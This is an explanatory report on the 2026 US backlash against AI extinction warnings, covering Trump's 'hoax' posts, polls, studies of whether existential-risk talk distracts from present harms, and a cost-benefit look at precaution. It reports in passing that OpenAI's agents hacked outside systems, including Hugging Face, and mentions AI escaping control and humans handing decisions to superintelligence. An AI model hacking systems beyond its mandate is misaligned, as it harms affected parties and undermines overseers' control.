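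Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observes that Trump was fitting the dispute into a story he already told about himself. Trump grouped the fear of AI with climate change, the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, and his impeachments, so a supporter who had never thought about alignment could now tell which side to be on.

Two other statements in the posts fit badly with the word "hoax". Trump claimed credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought an AI company could do something dangerous. According to ABC News in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as an insult to their business sense. But if the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, they can hardly be asking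 for them in order to crush their rivals, as David Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing a year earlier.

That same day, Trump called Jensen Huang while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, at a conference run by the hosts of *All-In*, a technology podcast. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". They agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had described the risks as overblown before, and his company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

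Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI.

Officials at the Defense Department blamed effective altruism. One of the department's accounts on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement, which makes the charge plausible to an outsider. But neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist.

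The attack also didn't fit everyone asking for a slower pace, who by then included Altman and Musk. Hardly anyone regards either as a product of effective altruism. Officials could answer all of them by naming the movement, without discussing what the agents had done in July.

### Sceptics inside the industry

Some people who work on AI also thought the alarm was excessive, for reasons unrelated to Trump's. The BBC interviewed several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some replied to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, from the Albanian news site Mesazhi, summarises the interviews. One former OpenAI employee, whom the summary doesn't name, had known Coxon there and thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence.

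Others gave their names, including Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, who argued that there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who founded an AI safety research company after seven years at DeepMind, thought people were laughing partly because the warnings were so old. He said employees of AI companies hadn't started thinking only the previous week that AI would kill everyone. He still saw many specific dangers worth preventing, such as users and hackers getting round a model's safeguards.

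Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, was much harsher. He told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He suspected that AI companies liked them because they help recruit a certain kind of employee. In this version of the hype argument, the audience for the warnings would be future staff rather than customers. That might explain why so many people at these companies hold the belief, and all of them could still be sincere.

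It is hard to say how many insiders are on each side. The BBC's interviews show that some reject the warnings, but the people who answered its journalist are not a representative sample. Interviews from the other side have the same problem. Later in the month Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of extinction at about even, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her as well, since an AI company pays her salary.

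Both groups do refute the idea that the industry holds a single view. Marks may be right that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior ones. That could be because senior staff know more, or because people with this worry founded the company and have been there the longest.

### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project tried to work out who was driving the attacks on safety advocates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he describes using AI tools and targeted keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared per day.

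The nine lines of attack included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and each rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks the interest in METR came from Amodei's essay, which had named it as a possible evaluator.

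Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the administration, including Leading the Future, its donor Andreessen Horowitz, two other advocacy groups that oppose regulation, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast. Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who regard talk of AI danger as industry hype. He concludes that accusations of a bought-and-paid-for campaign apply to the accusers as well as their targets.

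Johnston openly takes a side. His organisation campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it the year before. He grants that the well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. His method also has some problems.

The main limitation is that he looked for accounts that were pushing the criticism, so his data can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. Suppose 1,000 people criticised safety advocates that month and 50 of them had such ties. If those 50 posted most often and had the largest followings, a search for the most active accounts would find many of them. The industry would then seem to be behind the backlash even if the other 950 had reached the same opinion on their own. The use of AI tools adds some uncertainty, because a tool can mistake sarcasm for support or miss a complaint that uses unusual words.

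Johnston counts "existing liability laws are enough" as a line of attack, along with "doomer cult". The first is an ordinary policy argument, and including it makes the campaign look larger than it might under a stricter definition.

The timing doesn't help settle whether anyone coordinated the posts. Each line of attack became more common after Coxon resigned, but that would happen whether people were coordinating or just reacting to the same news. The Daily Wire's source had similarly inferred coordination among safety groups from how quickly they shared Coxon's post. If Johnston had run his searches on accounts that praised Coxon, he would surely have found a jump on the same day and some shared funders.

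Better evidence of coordination would be a leaked list of talking points, payments for particular posts, or distinctive phrases that appeared in many accounts before any public source had used them. Johnston does establish that, coordinated or not, several of the loudest voices complaining about a paid influence campaign belonged to, or had ties with, organisations that pay for influence.

### From the accord to the new Congress

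By the end of September Trump had changed his approach, though perhaps not his opinion. On the 29th he signed a safety accord with six company leaders, which is hard to reconcile with calling the dangers a hoax. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

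Both sides could accept the accord because they read it differently. Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text partly supports Amodei, since it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Huang, who had agreed with Trump two weeks earlier that people were too alarmed, also signed and said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times notes in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

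Other news that day raised doubts about self-policing. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share listing until it could make confident decisions about safety.

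In November Amodei moved from asking for voluntary steps to outlining a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. He still opposed a pause, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Some of his own employees had apparently gone further. In *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) discusses an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable models could be safely released, and that some were debating whether to train new ones at all.

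By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are all near-term harms rather than extinction risks. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong legislation, which Trump would still have to sign, had become much more likely.

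The bills that followed were mostly about the most powerful models. Transformer described three proposals from members of Congress in early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and none of these bills is law.

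The "hoax" framing caught on with the White House and its allies in the technology industry, though they also agreed to an accord that treats the dangers as real. More of the companies' own staff and leaders came to believe that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need outside checks, as did enough lawmakers to produce several bills. Coxon's stronger claim, that AI could kill everyone within a few years, spread most widely, but most candidates preferred to talk about electricity bills.

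The agreement between the companies' leaders was already under strain. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, but Axios stood by its report.

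Critics who had called Amodei too frightened of AI in September now suspected him of trusting it too much. The two charges can be consistent, because someone could want to build a superintelligence slowly if they expect people to rely on it for important decisions afterwards. Émile Torres had long said something similar about the whole safety movement. Amodei denies holding this view and distinguishes an AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs a society.

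## How the public responds to warnings of catastrophe

Critics of extinction warnings often say that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line in a reply to the editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords (the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament) thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyber-attacks and disinformation, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

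According to this argument, talk of extinction uses up public attention, money and political effort. It could use up any one of these without the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about their jobs while the few officials who understand AI spend all their time on bioweapons. Most of the direct evidence is about public attention.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

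Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that tone and politics would not vary between the groups.

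Participants then rated outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

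If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much reading about extinction changed the ratings.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
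| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The labels "could be chance" and "borderline" are based on a stricter standard than usual. Hoes and Gilardi used it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance.

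Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction, and mostly left their other worries unchanged or slightly increased them. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a drop of 0.42. That drop narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is odd if they took "existential" literally. Some may have been expressing a general level of worry regardless of the question.

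In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualifier "not automatically" seems about right, because participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Rating scales also let people give every harm a nine out of ten, but a newspaper's front page has limited space. The experiments also included a ranking task, but the published test of whether long-term risks distract from present ones relies on the ratings.

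The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support the stronger claim that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others too. The small rise in concern about immediate harm in the first experiment fits this, but the later experiments did not clearly confirm it.

### Money and lawmakers' time

The experiments did not test the claims about money and political effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

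Whether safety research takes money away from work on present harms depends on what its funders would otherwise have paid for. If Coefficient Giving, which also pays for global health work, had never taken an interest in AI, its safety grants might have gone to malaria nets instead, and researchers studying biased hiring tools would have been no better off. At a university with a fixed budget for AI research, though, a post in one field can mean one fewer post in the other. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

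*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through each premise of the distraction argument, including the premise that talk of extinction makes political leaders focus on future AI when they propose laws. It finds the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one topic has replaced the other, but a weaker one to someone who thinks present harms would otherwise have received even more attention. ChatGPT made everything about AI more newsworthy, so both topics could have grown while still competing for attention.

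Recent American politics provides evidence for and against the critics' claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. When the Trump administration stopped talking about AI safety in 2025, it dropped the issue of discrimination as well, which suggests that concern about extinction had not been keeping officials from addressing it. Candidates in the 2026 midterms campaigned on near-term harms, yet the bills that followed were mostly about the most powerful models. That looks more like what the critics predicted, although OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had by then given lawmakers a present reason to regulate those models.

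### Which warnings make people want to act

People can worry about something without being willing to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) investigated which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and take extinction risk seriously. They say that early warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act.

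An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. On average, each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message as important.

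Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came next and were the most consistent, while those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes. The abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, because it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI. It is also possible that the three messages about extinction weren't very good. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, was enough to lower the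 overall result for the mental health theme.

This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction raise concern, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose someone rates their worry about losing their job at nine out of ten and their worry about extinction at five. After reading frightening headlines, they might rate extinction at six and their job still at nine. Hoes and Gilardi would record a rise in concern about extinction and no distraction from the worry about jobs. If the same person then had to choose between a message about jobs and one about extinction, they would still choose jobs. When people have to choose between themes, one of the six will rank last even if people care about all of them.

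Together the two studies suggest that extinction draws less public attention than present harms do. That should partly reassure anyone who fears that warnings of extinction will distract the public from unemployment. It is less welcome for campaigners who lead with extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues advise them to start with everyday harms instead. Public anger about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, for instance, could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

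They also gave this advice ten months before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. They argued that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public, and that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low. Coxon's resignation showed that a warning of extinction can reach a huge audience, at least when it comes from an insider who has just given up his job. It is less clear whether those readers will act. Focus groups suggest that even worry about jobs rarely leads to political action, because many people think it is up to them to retrain.

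### Do people like the phrase "AI safety"?

Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how people respond to the ideas and vocabulary of effective altruism, has run three pilot studies on names and descriptions.

In the first study, about 1,400 American adults said how much they liked movements devoted to various causes. Each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the gap was large for factory farming and close to zero for pandemics, even though the stronger description of pandemics mentioned the destruction of humanity. The word "extinction" may therefore not be what puts people off. The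 two AI descriptions also differed in more than one way, so the study can't show which words mattered.

The second study tested names with and without explanations on about 2,100 Americans. Most names did worse without an explanation, mainly because more people stayed neutral about a phrase they didn't understand. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even without one. "Existential security" did rather badly, and "longtermism" did worse than the others however the researchers presented it.

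The third study, of about 1,200 British adults, included the phrase "AI safety". It was among the three best-liked items, with pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction. Effective altruism and action on climate change ranked slightly lower. AI safety was also one of the topics people most wanted to learn about. This surprised forecasters on the prediction site Manifold, who had given a 72 percent chance that people would prefer "effective giving".

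That is encouraging for people who work under the name, but everyone in the third study saw a description next to it, so they may have liked the description and been indifferent to the phrase. The study also didn't compare "AI safety" with rival terms, such as "security", which Peter Kyle preferred for the British institute. Researchers could compare them by showing different people the same description under the names "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI ethics".

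### What the press covers

Most people learn about AI's dangers from the news rather than from researchers, so the distraction argument also depends on what journalists choose to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The study used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven types of risk, with some articles covering more than one type.

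Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 percent of the American articles, more than any other type. Misuse by malicious people came next, with 31.1 percent. Failures and dangers of AI systems themselves, the category where extinction belongs along with ordinary malfunctions, appeared in 20 percent. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted news from 27 countries into a different set of categories, and existential risk came fifth out of six, ahead of only environmental risk.

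Both studies end two years before Coxon resigned. They also leave out many paywalled articles, so they may miss some of the most detailed reporting.

In the United States, coverage varied with an outlet's politics. The table compares outlets that Media Bias Fact Check, an independent rating site, classes as left or right, and omits those nearer the centre.

| Type of risk | Share of articles, left | Share of articles, right |
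|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they usually meant something different by it. They complained that Google's Gemini had shown the founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software picked her out. When they wrote about misuse, right-wing outlets feared that the government would use AI to suppress conservative views, while left-wing outlets were worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

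The two sides also differed on the dangers of AI systems themselves. Left-wing outlets concentrated on chatbots' failings, such as following flimsy safety rules, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI escaping control or annihilating humanity. Allaham and colleagues had only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets, so the pattern should be treated with some care, but it makes the politics of 2026 look less inevitable. Before Trump called the danger a hoax, conservative readers may have seen more about extinction than liberal readers did.

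### Polls before and after September 2026

Polls from before and after the September warnings may help show whether the warnings changed people's minds about the speed of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports figures from February, and YouGov (2026), which polls for The Economist, asked a similar question in May. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a poll that POLITICO commissioned in the days after Coxon's resignation from Public First, a London research firm (not the American campaign network of the same name). Ipsos polled for Reuters the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

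| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov for The Economist | 9–11 May | Is AI advancing too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| Public First for POLITICO | 13–15 September | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
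| Ipsos for Reuters | Ended 20 September | Would slowing AI down be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The February and October figures for "too fast" are nearly identical, and the May figure is higher. Pew let people say they were not sure, which AP-NORC apparently did not. Excluding those who were unsure, 75 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too quickly. Most Americans had thought so for months before Coxon became known, so it is hard to argue that the events of September changed the public's mind.

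In the Reuters poll, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters first asked the question in March. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance.

Longer trends also suggest that opinion moved earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found more movement with its own questions. It reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI had improved for two years and then worsened, with the biggest change among young adults.

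Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) interpreted the first worried poll answers as the usual reaction to new technology. The economist Robin Hanson told the magazine that people become much more frightened when a technology threatens to change society fundamentally, as with nuclear energy. This could explain the jump in 2023. But concern didn't fade over the next three years, as it might have if people were only reacting to novelty and then got used to chatbots. Nor did it rise as warnings of extinction multiplied, so most people may have made up their minds early.

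The wording of a poll question has a large effect on the answers. In April 2023, according to Reason, almost 70 percent of respondents in a YouGov poll endorsed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. POLITICO's 2026 figure of 48 percent was for a pause with no end date, which is a bigger thing to agree to, so it may not show that support fell. Reuters found that 73 percent thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a YouGov poll from the same week, found that most people wanted AI to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. These two views are consistent if people expect China to slow down too.

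*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and chose the survey's wording. In the survey, 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. The first option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the second put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, so few people would choose the second after reading the first. On another question, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but they were offered no alternative and told of no downsides.

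The institute published the full wording of its survey and tested several versions. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight of them, so the majority is probably real even if its size is uncertain. Support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the only other choice was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 percent wanted a ban in their area, compared with 38 percent when the other choice was a data centre with safety rules.

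Surveys can appear to support either side, depending on what they ask. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. This is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's survey, because someone can want an off switch for AI and still worry more about their wages.

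More people tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction from AI than say the risk is high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival in late September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which covers a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reports that only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction in October. These results are compatible, because a person can be concerned about a risk they consider small. POLITICO's poll, which offered more options, found that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

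In the ABC poll, people were more worried about other dangers. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Polls by Quinnipiac University and CBS News both found that people worried more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. These answers are consistent with the message test and help explain why candidates talked so little about extinction.

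Few pollsters seem to have asked directly whether the warnings are exaggerated. In 2023, 119 people at a Yale conference for chief executives were asked, and most said that the risks of AI were not overstated. In the ABC figures, two-thirds of Americans don't see a high risk of extinction, but that doesn't show how many think the warnings are exaggerated. Some of them must, but others may think that even a low risk deserves action.

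The clearest change after September may be the wider gap between the parties. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the week after Trump's "hoax" posts.

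Trump's posts may have caused some of this, but comparing different polls can't prove it, and not every poll fits the pattern. In mid-September, POLITICO found that 17 percent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News reported that views did not closely follow party. Even in October, Republicans were about evenly split on whether AI was moving too fast, and most still wanted the government to keep it under human control.

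## Have safety researchers been overcautious?

Safety researchers are overcautious if they demand precautions whose drawbacks outweigh the harm those precautions are expected to prevent. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but that doesn't settle whether researchers are overcautious, because the public could be too. A researcher might be right to ask for testing but wrong to ask for a pause, so critics have to argue against each precaution separately.

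### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm without the precaution, r is the share of that chance the precaution removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is what the precaution costs.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would cost the AI industry $10 billion and halve the chance of a cyber-attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of an attack without the rule were 2 percent, the rule would break even, because halving that chance would prevent $10 billion of damage on average. An official who puts the chance at 5 percent should support the rule, because it would save $25 billion on average, while one who puts it at 1 percent should oppose the rule, because it would save only $5 billion.

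This test doesn't require an exact probability. Kantrowitz, in Big Technology, calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", and he may be right. But someone who can't choose between 5 percent and 30 percent can still be sure that both are above 2 percent. The test gives no answer when the range a person finds plausible includes the break-even figure, as a range from 0.1 to 20 percent would.

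The public debate is mostly about p. Yann LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. The other terms matter as much. David Sacks objected to voluntary testing because of C, since he expected the testing to turn into a licensing system. Landau-Taylor objected to delay because of r, since he doubted that governments would do anything useful with the time.

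The value of r can even be negative, as when a careful company stops and a reckless one takes the lead. Such a precaution isn't worth taking even if it requires no sacrifice. Critics make a similar complaint about the safety movement's early support for DeepMind and OpenAI.

A high p(doom) therefore doesn't settle what to do. *Varieties of doom*, whose author used to give a figure of 12 percent, rejects the idea that anything above 10 percent makes the right course obvious. A 12 percent chance of doom is no reason to spend money on a measure that wouldn't reduce it.

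A permanent loss such as extinction changes the calculation in two ways. L becomes enormous, because extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent any later generations. People also can't wait for evidence of the harm before acting. After a cyber-attack, a government can repair the damage and write a better rule, which nobody could do after extinction.

Delayed benefits raise C. Suppose 10,000 people a year had an illness like the one that killed Dario Amodei's father, and a new treatment would cut the death rate from 50 percent to 5 percent. Each year's delay in finding it would result in 4,500 more deaths. A pause that held up a hundred such treatments for a year would result in 450,000 more. People who expect more from AI should put C higher still. One of them is Messer (2026), who thinks, in *The death of humanity*, that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving.

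If a one-year pause led to 450,000 deaths but halved the risk of an extinction that would kill eight billion people, it would be worth taking whenever that risk was above about one in 9,000. Critics reasonably distrust an argument in which L, the number of lives at stake, is so large that almost any precaution passes. But the doubtful number here is r, the share of the risk that the pause removes, because a single year is unlikely to halve it. If the pause removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability of extinction, p, would be 5.6 percent, and AI researchers disagree about whether the danger is that high. Delay might also carry a catastrophic risk of its own, if AI would help to stop an engineered pandemic.

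### Why quiet years prove little

Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has not killed millions of people or brought down a country. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that safety researchers have been overcautious, though it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds that the first forecaster is right by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, because the first gave such a year a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent. After ten such years the odds fall to about 0.39, so the observer should still give the first forecaster about a 28 percent chance of being right. It would take 31 years without a disaster to bring that below 5 percent.

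One disaster would shift the odds much faster. The first forecaster thought a disaster ten times as likely as the second did, so even odds would become ten to one in the first forecaster's favor.

This calculation assumes that the danger is the same every year, and hardly anyone who fears superintelligence believes that. They expect the danger to arrive once AI passes some level of ability. Both they and the sceptics expect no disaster before then, so years without one don't favour either view. Critics can object that this makes the fear very hard to refute. The best answer is for those who hold it to specify in advance what should go wrong with weaker systems first.

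A warning that prevents harm looks like a false alarm. If testers find that a model would help someone make a nerve agent, and its developer fixes the problem, outsiders see a warning and no harm, just as they would if the model had never been dangerous. Banks have kept operating since Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April 2026, but that doesn't show whether the limit was necessary.

Past scares have the same ambiguity. Palladium lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, resource depletion and overpopulation among the things people expected to destroy civilisation. Some of these fears were wrong. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would collapse when coal, then industry's only source of power, ran out, but people found other fuels. Other fears faded partly because people acted on them, for instance by passing clean-air laws. Counting every one of these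 fears as a false alarm would exaggerate how often warnings are wrong, but crediting prevention every time would hide the real false alarms.

### The record since 2019

GPT-2, a language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs, is probably the best example of overcaution. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published a copy.

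GPT-2 looks weak now, and people often joke about OpenAI's fear of it. On the test above, p was low, and r was low because other people could copy the model. But C was also low, because most researchers lost only nine months with a model that had few practical uses. The harms OpenAI had in mind did arrive later, with better models. OpenAI worried too much about GPT-2, but its concern about where the technology was heading was reasonable.

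Singal reports in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI held back another model, its latest, in September 2026, this time because of safety concerns. This decision was harder to ridicule because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

The pause letter of March 2023 is a less clear case. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted two months later that nobody had put the six-month moratorium into effect, and nobody ever did. No disaster occurred in those six months, but that doesn't make the letter a failed forecast, because the signatories hadn't predicted one in that time. They wanted the six months to write safety protocols.

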